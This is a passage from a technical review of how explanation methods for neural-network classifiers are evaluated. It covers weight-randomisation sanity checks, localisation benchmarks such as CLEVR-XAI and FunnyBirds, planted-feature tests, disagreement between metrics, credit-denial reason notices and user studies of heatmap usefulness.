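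This second reason explains high similarity better in the early steps than at the end, when no trained layer is left. Adebayo's team found Guided Backprop almost unchanged even at that point, so this reason doesn't fully account for its result. Binder and colleagues still accept that scrambling the weights should affect an explanation. They recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

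### Repairs and present use

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (the letters stand for "model parameter randomisation test") uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise on the comparison. Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of pictures and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes once the entire network is random:

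score = (complexity with random weights − complexity with trained weights) / complexity with trained weights

If the complexity rises from 8 to 10, the score is 0.25. Pure noise, a constant map and an edge detector would all score about zero, because their complexity doesn't depend on the weights. This deals with the objection about noise, and randomising every layer deals with the one about intact lower layers. But the score depends on the assumption that a random network should produce a more complex explanation. A heatmap that moved from a dog to an equally compact patch of grass would score zero, even though it had responded to the change in the model.

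Some researchers now use the repaired test, but it hasn't replaced the original. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which compares methods for satellite and aerial images, uses Efficient MPRT together with a check that the explanation differs between categories. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) uses the older version, randomizing layers from the top down, from the bottom up and one at a time. Binder's team had suggested that the bottom-up order might be more meaningful because it destroys the strong lower-layer signals first.

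*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the original top-down test on a new kind of image classifier and drops the signs before computing the correlations. It takes the low similarity as evidence that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The test can't support that conclusion, because random noise would also produce low similarity.

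## Can an explanation be checked against a known answer?

Localisation metrics, unlike removal, stability and randomisation tests, require someone to say which features an explanation ought to highlight. On ordinary photographs, the right region is usually a box that people drew around the object.

### Boxes around objects

Researchers commonly use three scores:

- In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its single most important pixel lies inside the box. The result is the share of images with a hit.
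- For overlap with the box, researchers keep only the pixels above some threshold. They divide the area that these pixels share with the box by the area that the two cover together. This is known as intersection over union.
- The share of importance inside the box is the sum of the importance numbers inside it divided by the sum over the whole image.

Suppose a photograph of a horse has only 16 cells, with the importance numbers below. The box around the horse contains the four bold cells.

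| | Far left | Centre left | Centre right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper middle | 0 | **4** | **3** | 0 |
| Lower middle | 0 | **3** | **2** | 0 |
| Bottom | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The highest number, 6, lies outside the box, so the heatmap fails the pointing game. With a threshold of 2, five cells remain, four of them in the box, and the overlap is 4/5 = 0.8. With a threshold of 3, it is 3/5 = 0.6. The share of importance inside the box is 12/20 = 0.6, compared with 0.25 for a heatmap that gives every cell the same number. Whether the heatmap looks like a failure or a success therefore depends on the metric and the threshold.

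*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) describes further weaknesses. A heatmap that always points to the middle of the picture scores well in the pointing game. Heatmaps score higher on overlap when they cover the whole object, although a classifier may recognise a horse by its head alone.

The bigger problem is that the box shows where a person would look. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues described a classifier that recognised many horses by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. A faithful heatmap for a classifier that read only the tag would put all its importance in the bottom left cell, and would score zero on all three metrics. An unfaithful heatmap that covered the horse would score well. Arras and colleagues cite similar cases, such as classifiers that miss a cow on a beach or see a "herd of sheep" in an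 empty green landscape. Unless there is separate evidence that the model uses the object, these scores measure plausibility. (The genomics audit's comparison with known binding sites has the same limitation.)

### Photographs in a grid

One remedy is to control what the model can use. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, start from an existing test, the grid pointing game, which places four photographs of different categories in a two-by-two grid. The test measures the share of a heatmap's positive importance that falls in the correct cell, so a uniform heatmap gets 0.25. The researchers used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, so that each cell would contain strong evidence for its own category and little for the others.

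If two photographs in a grid show different breeds of dog, the fur in one may raise the score for the other, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight both. To prevent this, Rao and colleagues pass each photograph separately through the layers that detect patterns and give each cell its own classifier at the end, so the score for one cell can't depend on the others. They also put the same category in two opposite corners, which exposes methods that highlight anything dog-like whether or not the model used it.

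The team tested each method on 2,000 heatmaps per setting, with two networks trained on ImageNet. In the ordinary grid, gradient-based heatmaps of the whole network were so noisy that positive importance was nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. Grad-CAM localised well, but it normally explains only the last part of the network, which is an easier task. Integrated Gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the same part.

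With the connections cut, the gradient-based methods were nearly perfect, but Grad-CAM did worse than in the ordinary grid. Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole picture, so it highlighted both copies of the repeated category although only one could affect the score. RISE also did badly, because its random masks often cover parts of several cells, so RISE assigns importance to all of them.

The near-perfect result for gradients was almost guaranteed, because the gradient of a score with respect to a disconnected pixel is always zero. The test shows when a method gives credit to pixels that can't have mattered, but, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't measure how a method distributes importance within the right cell, so a heatmap that highlighted an arbitrary corner of that cell would get full marks.

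This also affects how to read their proposed improvement, blurring the heatmaps. On one network, blurring Integrated Gradients with a filter 257 pixels wide made it localise better than Grad-CAM in the ordinary grid. Across images, the correlation between the two methods' localisation scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80. But the filter was wider than a grid cell, which was 224 pixels wide, so the blur removed much of the detail within each cell, and the score ignores that detail anyway. Blurring helped a related method, the gradient multiplied by the input, on one network but not on the other.

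*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) extended the work to seven networks and added LRP, which localised best overall. LRP's results depended heavily on a setting that gives extra weight to positive contributions, which probably suits the metric because the score counts only positive importance. The paper also notes that LRP can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. Someone could therefore build an equivalent network in which LRP assigns importance to the disconnected cells.

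### Synthetic scenes

Computer-generated pictures allow finer control, because their designers decide what every pixel shows. CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark of Arras and colleagues, uses scenes of coloured blocks, balls and cylinders on a plain grey surface. A network receives a picture and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the heatmap should highlight the pixels of that sphere. The background contains no useful information, and the relevant object changes with the question. The benchmark has 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 that are more complex. The network answered 98.2% of the single-object questions correctly.

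The table gives the average share of importance for simple questions that the network answered correctly:

| Method | On the target object | On the target, large targets only | On any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

This nearly reverses the result of the weight-scrambling test, which Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backprop failed. Arras and colleagues blame that test for being too far removed from the prediction. Their own ranking also depends on the set-up, because the plain gradient beats Guided Backprop when the target is large.

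The scores are also somewhat inflated. The team openly says it tried several variants of each method and ten ways of combining the three colour channels, then reported whichever scored best on this same benchmark. The choice of variant can have a large effect. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with a grey replacement value but only 0.27 with the black one its inventors used. Samek also helped invent LRP, the top-scoring method. However, the ranking stayed much the same on the complex questions, for which the team kept the settings it had already chosen.

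It is less certain that the target object is the whole answer. To find the tiny cyan sphere, a network has to rule out the other objects, so a faithful heatmap might give them some importance. Integrated Gradients put 71% of its importance on the target and 97% on objects of any kind. The 26-point difference could be error, or it could reflect the network's search. Arras and colleagues checked their assumption with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself, and the scores hardly changed. This is reassuring, but the network still has to find the object first, and the check relies on the same heatmaps that the benchmark is supposed to test.

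*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) addresses a problem with removal tests, which can give the network unfamiliar inputs. The researchers generated 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Some training pictures lack one or more of these parts, so the network has already seen birds without a beak, for example. The researchers remove one part at a time, record the drop in the score, and compare the drops with the importance that the explanation gives to each part.

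The known answer here is an estimate, made by removing one part at a time. This works well if the network treats each part separately, which Hesse and colleagues state as an assumption and concede may be false. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing one may not change the network's output, as with the two ears of the toy dog.

For another score, they list every set of parts that is sufficient to identify the species. A network with near-perfect accuracy must use at least one of these sets, but nobody knows which, so the score uses whichever set best matches the explanation. This avoids penalising a correct explanation, but it can also give full marks to one that names a sufficient set the network ignores. Their other tests, which remove parts and rerun the network, can catch some of these errors.

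BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, scored best overall across 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Among methods that work with any network, Integrated Gradients did best on average. But the order of the methods changed between networks, and every method was weak at ranking the parts by importance.

The known parts also made it possible to test ProtoPNet, which explains a classification by matching patches of the picture to similar-looking patches from the training data. The two patches shared a bird part in only 510 of 1,000 matches, and 26.3% of the patches in the test pictures touched no bird part.

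### Forcing the model to use a planted feature

Synthetic scenes show where the useful information is, but a network may have several ways to use it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, close off the alternatives:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and replace the labels with random ones, so that nothing in the original pictures predicts the label.
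2. Alter part of every picture that now has the positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region.
3. Train a network on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy on new ones.

A network that ignored the alteration would be right about half the time. A network that gets over 95% right must be using the alteration, so nearly all the importance should fall in the region where alterations occur. More generally, if labels stay the same with probability r and flip otherwise, the expected accuracy without the planted feature is at most the larger of r and 1 − r.

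Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration, and 70 of them scored above 95%. They tried five explanation methods on these networks: SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME. None consistently put nearly all the importance in the right region. SHAP did best, putting 69% of the importance there on average when the region covered 40% of the picture, compared with about 40% for random numbers. The methods often detected a watermark better in pictures that had one than in pictures where its absence decided the answer. SHAP also worked better on more visible watermarks, although people most need help with the ones they would overlook.

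The team applied the same idea to text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network with over 97% accuracy had to rely on these words, which made up 7.9% of the text, but they received only 8.6% of the attention weight. The average over eleven training runs was 10.3%.

It is possible to pass the test. Rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, picked out the articles almost perfectly in nearly every case. They did worse when the articles in only one half of each review matched the label, and sometimes selected irrelevant articles from the other half.

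### When the planted answer is wrong

Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues built a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal, and argued that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on that dataset and found that it could classify the pictures from the background alone or from the animal alone, so highlights on the animal could have been correct. Zhou and colleagues raise a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019), in which an added object matches the label but the network could succeed using the background. In both cases, the benchmark might penalise a faithful explanation.

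A subtler mistake is to overlook the information in missing features. Suppose positive pictures have a watermark along the top edge and negative ones have it along the bottom. A network can recognise a negative picture by the lack of a watermark at the top, so an explanation that marks the top edge as important would be correct. Zhou and colleagues accept importance in any region that an alteration could have touched.

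Of these designs, Zhou and colleagues' random labels give the strongest guarantee of a known answer, but they also make the task less realistic. Real medical scans contain many partly useful signals, and a network may combine them. When Zhou and colleagues kept more of the original labels, the network could use both the bird and the watermark, so there was no longer a single correct way to divide importance between them.

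Success on an artificial task may also not carry over to ordinary models. *AttributionLab* (2023), a fully synthetic benchmark, acknowledges that its settings may look primitive beside real data, but argues that they allow controlled tests before deployment. Hesse and colleagues recommend benchmarks with natural images alongside their own. Failure on an artificial task is usually more informative than success. There is little reason to trust a method to find an unknown flaw in a medical dataset if it can't find a plain watermark that decides every label, but a method that picks out blocks on a grey surface could still fail on a crowded photograph.

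Failures may also be specific to the set-up. Grad-CAM was among the better methods in the ordinary photograph grid but came last in the CLEVR-XAI table, and the two tests used different networks and objects of different sizes. To find out whether a method suits their own classifier, researchers would do better to plant a feature in their own data and train the same kind of network on it than to rely on a published ranking.

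### Scoring without an ideal explanation

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, argue against comparing explanations with an ideal one at all. They propose three principles for metrics that score feature attributions of single predictions:

- Local contextualisation: the metric should not always prefer the same explanation when the input changes.
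- Model relativism: it should not always prefer the same explanation when the model changes.
- On-manifold evaluation: the score should not depend on how the model treats inputs unlike the real data.

A box around a horse violates model relativism because it stays the same whether the model uses the horse or the tag. Rawal and colleagues give another example from benchmarks for simple models, where researchers often treat the weights of a model such as 0.7·x1 + 0.3·x2 as the ideal explanation for every input. This violates local contextualisation. Many comparison metrics also check only the order and signs of the importance numbers. They would give an explanation the same score whether the model's weights were (0.99, 0.01) or (0.99, 0.98), even though x2 hardly matters in the first model and matters almost as much as x1 in the second.

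The argument is strong against boxes but weaker against known answers in general, because a metric could compare the sizes of the numbers, and an ideal explanation could vary with the input by multiplying each weight by the feature's value. Part of the objection also does not apply to the planted features of Zhou and colleagues, because the accuracy check ties the answer to the particular network.

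Their alternative, AXE, asks whether the highlighted features are enough to predict the model's output. It works on tables of data as follows:

1. For one input, take the n features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Looking only at those features, find the k most similar rows in the dataset.
3. Use the model's outputs for those rows to predict its output for the original input.
4. Repeat for every input, and report how often the prediction is right.

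Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever x1 is above zero, and the data form four equal clusters around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). If an explanation for the input (2, 2) ranks x1 highest, AXE uses neighbours from the two clusters with positive x1, where the model always answers "yes", and the score is near 1. If the explanation ranks x2 highest, the neighbours come from the two upper clusters, where half the answers are "no", and the score is about 0.5. A metric that measures how the output changes when the features are altered slightly would not distinguish the two explanations until the changes to x1 were large enough to cross zero, and by then many altered inputs would fall outside the clusters.

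Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models designed to hide discrimination from explanation methods. These models base decisions on sex or race when given real lending or criminal justice data, but use a harmless feature when given the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. The team checked whether each metric scored an explanation that named the protected feature higher than one that named a harmless decoy. AXE did so for all ten models. Two metrics based on making small changes to features failed in 10 of 20 checks. For one lending model, AXE gave 0.990 to the explanation that named the protected feature and 0.690 to the one that named the decoy.

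This test required the team to know which feature the models used. It also left out the hardest case, because the decoys predicted the outputs much less well than the protected features did. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. In the husky classifier's training photographs, for instance, the animal predicts the output as well as the snow does, so AXE can't show which one the classifier relies on. Unusual inputs, such as a husky in snow, could help distinguish the two, but AXE avoids them.

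The follow-up by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, applies the principles to groups of models that make similar predictions in different ways. It argues that good explanations should reveal how the models differ and help people choose between them. AXE can help where the models' outputs differ. But it uses only the dataset, the model's outputs and the explanations, so two models that give the same output for every row get the same score for any given set of explanations, even if one relies on race and the other on a postcode that happens to match it.

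## Do the metrics agree, and do they predict usefulness?

Dembinsky and colleagues compiled more than 400 metrics for scoring explanation methods, in 41 groups. Many of the metrics are minor variants. Eighteen of the groups directly measure faithfulness, and three more do so in part. The most popular approach, with 119 publications, compares an explanation with a known answer, such as a box around the object. Another approach, with 75, removes highly ranked features. Few metrics come with a threshold for a good score. The choice of metric would hardly matter if they all ranked explanation methods in the same order. Dembinsky's team reviewed the metrics without running them, but other teams have tested how they behave.

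### From one photograph to the next

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their tests from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners who give a person the same tests reach similar results. Here the neural network plays the person, each explanation method is a test, and each photograph is an examiner. A metric that gives inconsistent results can't be a good measure of anything. The team asked three questions:

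- Does a metric rank the explanation methods in the same order on every photograph?
- Do the scores of different methods rise and fall together from photograph to photograph?
- Do different metrics agree about the heatmaps of a single method?

They answered the question about rankings with a statistic called Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the photographs' rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An α of 1 means the ranking is the same for every photograph, and 0 means the rankings are random.

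Tomsett and colleagues tested metrics for explanation methods on a network that classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection with 86% accuracy. They made heatmaps with four explanation methods, including plain gradients and SHAP, and also with an edge detector that ignores the network. They scored the heatmaps by pixel flipping, which removes pixels in order of importance, starting with either the most or the least important. They also used a metric that replaces one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's importance with the drop in the network's output. The metrics could be statistically unreliable for individual heatmaps and sensitive to details such as the replacement value. They also didn't measure the same notion of faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that rankings of explanation methods based on such metrics can be untrustworthy.

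A low α is a more serious problem for single heatmaps than for averages. With two explanation methods and many photographs, α is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of photographs on which the better-scoring method wins. If it wins on 75% of them, α is only 0.25, and if it wins on 55%, α is 0.01. Yet a method with a 55% chance of winning on each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10 would almost certainly win on most of them. So when α is low, the ranking on any one photograph is hard to predict, but the average ranking may still be stable. Some of the variation may also be real, since one method could be more faithful for ships and another for frogs.

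Tomsett and colleagues take it as a sign of reliability when different explanation methods' scores rise and fall together across photographs, but this is also debatable. If every method scores well on the same fragile photographs, where any damage lowers the network's output, the metric may mostly be measuring how fragile the photographs are.

Researchers have continued to use these tests. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) computes α and the correlations between metrics, and *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of the reliability tests. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changing how the classifier is trained to make the rankings more consistent. This may make the benchmark steadier, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

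### Metrics that reward meaningless heatmaps

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) made a broader comparison, applying 14 metrics to nine explanation methods and three dummies that use no information about the network: a map of random numbers, an edge detector, and a smooth blob centered in the picture. The tests used 2,000 photographs from ImageNet with two networks, and 2,000 from CIFAR-10 with one.

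To compare two metrics, they averaged each method's scores over the photographs and calculated Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both metrics rank the methods identically and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. A τ of 0.9 means that the metrics agree on the order of 95% of all pairs of methods. Outside the faithfulness family, some metrics agreed closely:

| Pair of metrics | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
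|---|---|---|---|
| Two measures of how concentrated a heatmap is | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Maximum and average change after small input changes | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Change after scrambling the weights, and change when explaining another category | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

No pair of faithfulness metrics was significantly correlated on all three combinations of network and dataset. The closest pair, two metrics that both correlate importance with the drop in the network's output, had correlations of 0.82 and 0.73 on ImageNet. Metrics from different families also showed no significant correlation that held for both ImageNet networks, but this is less worrying because they are supposed to measure different things.

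A good faithfulness metric should presumably rank all three dummies near the bottom, but none did so consistently. With ResNet-50, pixel flipping ranked the random map well, and so did Selectivity, a version of pixel flipping that removes patches instead of single pixels. The Monotonicity metric checks whether the network's confidence grows as features are added in order of increasing importance. One form of it ranked the central blob best or worst depending on the dataset. Among the stability metrics, the local Lipschitz estimate rated the edge detector one of the best methods, although small changes to a picture can create new edges. Max-sensitivity and its average version ranked the dummies as expected.

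The random map's good rank is the strongest evidence against a faithfulness metric. A central blob may really cover influential pixels, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and a classifier may well use edges, but random numbers contain no information about the image or the classifier. The random map probably ranks well because changing scattered pixels disrupts the classifier. Stassin and colleagues noticed that gradient heatmaps, which are also speckled, usually outperform other methods on these metrics. They therefore recommend using the metrics only to compare methods whose heatmaps look alike.

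The study also tried four replacement values. Selectivity ranked the methods in nearly the same order whichever value was used, with correlations above 0.85. For pixel flipping and Monotonicity, some correlations fell below 0.2. But Selectivity was also one of the two metrics that gave the random map a good rank, so it is consistent without being valid. The individual correlations are imprecise because the study compared only twelve sources of heatmaps, including the dummies.

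Hedström and colleagues developed MetaQuantus to test metrics when the correct explanation is unknown. It checks that a metric's results stay stable under minor noise and change under major disruption. A metric can pass both checks without measuring faithfulness. For example, the overlap between a heatmap and a box around a horse would probably stay about the same under faint noise and change if the network's weights were scrambled.

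Stassin's rankings differed between networks and datasets, so results from a single network are weak evidence about a metric. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) presents LATEC, a much larger benchmark that covers 17 explanation methods, 20 metrics and various network architectures. Its 7,560 combinations span ordinary images, 3D point clouds and 3D volumes. The paper documents gaps and inconsistencies between 18 earlier comparisons, analyses how the metrics rank the methods, and uses the results to propose a more robust way of evaluating explanations.

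Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who concluded in a 2025 study that fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite Azzolin and colleagues, who questioned that year whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal for networks that process graphs.

### When the explanation methods disagree

Explanation methods can also disagree with one another by highlighting different features for the same output. This is a separate problem from two metrics ranking those explanations differently. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% said they had run into conflicts between explanation methods in their daily work. This fits the low correlations the team measured between methods.

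Krishna and colleagues hope that principled metrics will help practitioners identify reliable explanations when methods conflict. But if metrics such as pixel flipping and infidelity also conflict, practitioners will have to choose a metric before they can use it to choose between methods such as LIME and SHAP.

Another approach is to make the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods give more similar results, and lets the developer control how much disagreement remains. This could be convenient, but agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness, because two methods can miss the same things. Agreement is also less informative when the model was trained to produce it.

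### Bad measurement or an unfinished definition?

Suppose two metrics rank the same explanations differently. One reading is that at least one of them measures faithfulness badly, like a faulty thermometer. Researchers could then hope to find the faulty metric and repair or discard it. Shanklin and colleagues propose another reading, in which the word "faithful" leaves important choices open and the metrics make those choices differently. They break a metric down into three parts:

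- the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs the tester sets against the original
- the assessment, meaning what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- the aggregation, meaning how the assessments combine into a single score

They rewrote eight existing metrics in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Five of them look like this:

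| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the selected features | A larger drop in the output is better | None needed, as there is one comparison |
| Pixel flipping | The input with more and more of the top-ranked features replaced | A larger drop is better | Average |
| Sufficiency | The selected features alone | A smaller drop is better | None needed |
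| Infidelity | The input after random changes | A smaller squared error in the predicted drop is better | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random groups of features replaced | The actual drop, paired with the group's total importance | Correlation |

The table shows that comprehensiveness and pixel flipping score the model's response in the same way and differ only in which inputs they compare. The scheme covers only tests that measure a fixed model's outputs, so it excludes retraining tests such as ROAR.

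Shanklin and colleagues give two arguments for their reading. One is that each rewritten metric reproduces the original exactly, so the metrics must differ in what they measure, not in how accurately they measure it. This is not very convincing, because an exact formula doesn't show that its inventor wanted to measure only that quantity. The height of the liquid in a badly made thermometer is also an exact quantity, but the maker was still trying to measure temperature.

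Their better argument is that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, which a heatmap or a list of selected words doesn't do by itself. Importance numbers, for example, may be predictions about the size of a change or only a ranking of the features. Someone has to decide which claim an explanation makes before its accuracy can be tested.

Both readings seem right, but for different cases. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness would disagree about one ear of the toy dog even if researchers measured both perfectly, because sufficiency measures whether the ear is enough and comprehensiveness measures whether it is needed. The metric is at fault for ranking the random map well, because there is no sensible use for which random numbers are a faithful explanation. Replacement values are harder to classify. Choosing black over noise may be a crude way to approximate an agreed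 comparison, or it may change what the explanation is supposed to show. Shanklin and colleagues accept that such choices can do either.

### Which reasons should a bank give?

If the definition is unfinished, the setting in which people use an explanation might complete it. Shanklin and colleagues try this approach on credit denials. A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", which, under the official interpretation of the rules, must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notice is meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their record or correct errors in it.

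Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, for which the bank later filed a patent application. It works as follows:

1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Group related features into factors, such as credit history.
3. Use a version of SHAP to divide the difference in risk score between the applicant and the reference among the factors.
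4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues show that, among notices with the same number of reasons, the bank's procedure produces the same ranking as a particular faithfulness metric, so it chooses the notice that scores best on that metric. The metric replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, then correlates the fall in the risk score with the fraction of the notice's named factors that were in the group. The question is whether the law and the purpose of the notice support the choices behind this ranking.

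One of these choices is the reference profile with which the applicant is compared. Suppose an applicant's payment history adds 3 points of risk compared with people who were barely approved, and their debt adds 2. Compared with much stronger applicants, the differences are 4 and 6. The main reason for the denial is then payment history under the first comparison and debt under the second. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each feature, but the procedure allows others. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show applicants where they fell short of qualifying. Their case is reasonable, but the official guidance only partly supports it. One of its two examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, while the other uses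 the average of all applicants.

It is harder to decide what to do when factors have a joint effect. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Two other factors act independently:

| Factor | Share under the bank's procedure | Fall in the risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
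| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and credit inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had a wrong figure for the applicant's use of credit, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

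The bank could instead rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, but this also fails when two factors are bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes it to neither factor. The dog's two ears caused the same problem. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice counts somewhat against the bank's ranking but doesn't provide a rule to replace it.

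The case gives good grounds for choosing a reference near the threshold, but it leaves joint effects undecided, and the paper doesn't examine the assessment or the aggregation. Credit denials are also an unusually favourable setting because they come with a legal text, official examples and a stated purpose. A doctor looking at a heatmap of a scan has much less guidance. Still, the scheme lets an auditor ask a bank why it chose a certain reference profile, a choice that a single faithfulness score would have hidden.

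### Do better scores mean more useful explanations?

A metric might also be worth trusting if it predicts which explanations help people. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,150 participants recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with an image classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some saw heatmaps while they studied, but nobody saw them during the tests, so a heatmap couldn't help just by giving away the answer. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, and about 30 people per group remained in the analysis.

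The usefulness score is essentially the accuracy of people who had studied with heatmaps divided by the accuracy of people who had studied without them. A score of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference. A control group saw heatmaps that didn't depend on the classifier, in case any coloured picture made people pay more attention.

The team used three tasks. One was a version of the husky and wolf problem, with a classifier that relied on the background. Another was to distinguish two families of leaves, which is hard for non-experts. The last used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the classifier had misclassified.

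| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On the husky task, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly helped people predict the classifier's answers. In the last round, people who had studied with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1% of the answers, compared with 62.9% for people without heatmaps. On the leaf task, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly. No method helped on the fox task. The plain gradient was one of the least useful methods on the husky task but tied for first on the leaf task, so no fixed ranking of methods could have predicted usefulness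 on both.

Colin and colleagues then compared these results with deletion scores and found no pattern that explained why heatmaps failed on the foxes. On the other two tasks, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores, and the overall relationship was weak and possibly negative. They conclude that making explanations score better on faithfulness doesn't make them more useful, and that too much focus on faithfulness may even make them less useful.

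The evidence for this is thin because each task had only six explanation methods. With six points, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.8. The study makes a very strong positive link unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. It also can't show whether the link is weak because deletion is a poor measure of faithfulness or because people can't use a faithful heatmap. In the second case, even a perfect faithfulness metric could fail to predict usefulness.

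Colin's team looked for other reasons why heatmaps fail. They estimated each heatmap's visual complexity from the size of its compressed file. Simpler heatmaps were clearly more useful on one task, but complexity couldn't explain why heatmaps failed on the fox task. The visual similarity between the highlighted regions of the two categories was a better predictor. A heatmap shows which parts of an image the classifier uses, but not which features of those parts matter. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, people still don't know whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. This explanation is plausible, but the team tested several hypotheses on only three tasks, so it needs confirmation on others.

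The participants were also lay people, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may need different explanations. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman examined how carefully researchers treat such limits in 220 papers with user studies of explanations, published between 2012 and July 2022. In 194 of them (88.2%), the researchers gave no reason for the number of participants, such as a limited budget or a calculation of how many people the study needed to detect an effect. Without a reason, readers can't tell whether "no significant difference" means that an explanation didn't help or that too few people took part.

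Peters and Carman also found that 150 papers (68.2%) drew conclusions about people or users in general. They counted a paper if it had even one broad sentence in its abstract, results, discussion or conclusion, even if the researchers were more careful elsewhere. "Users prefer diverse explanations" would count as broad, while "participants preferred diverse explanations" would not. Some of the 150 papers may therefore have done little more than describe their findings in the present tense.

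Broad claims would be easier to defend if they came from larger studies. Among the 126 purely quantitative papers, Peters and Carman found no significant link between sample size and breadth of claims (p = 0.061). When they left out papers that had not yet passed peer review, those with broad claims did have larger samples (p = 0.027). The two results are so close that neither is strong evidence. Of the 152 papers that presented their participants as lay users, 107 showed no sign that the researchers had asked about a technical background, which is known to affect how people respond to explanations. Of those 107 papers, 84 still drew broad conclusions.

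## Can scores be selected the way examples are?

An average score over a thousand images includes the failures that a page of three heatmaps can leave out. But someone has to choose the test's settings, and other settings may give a different average. A researcher who tries several settings and publishes only the best score for their method has cherry-picked the result. Even a researcher who tries just one has what methodologists call analytic flexibility, the freedom to choose among several defensible settings.

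### Eighteen ways to run one test

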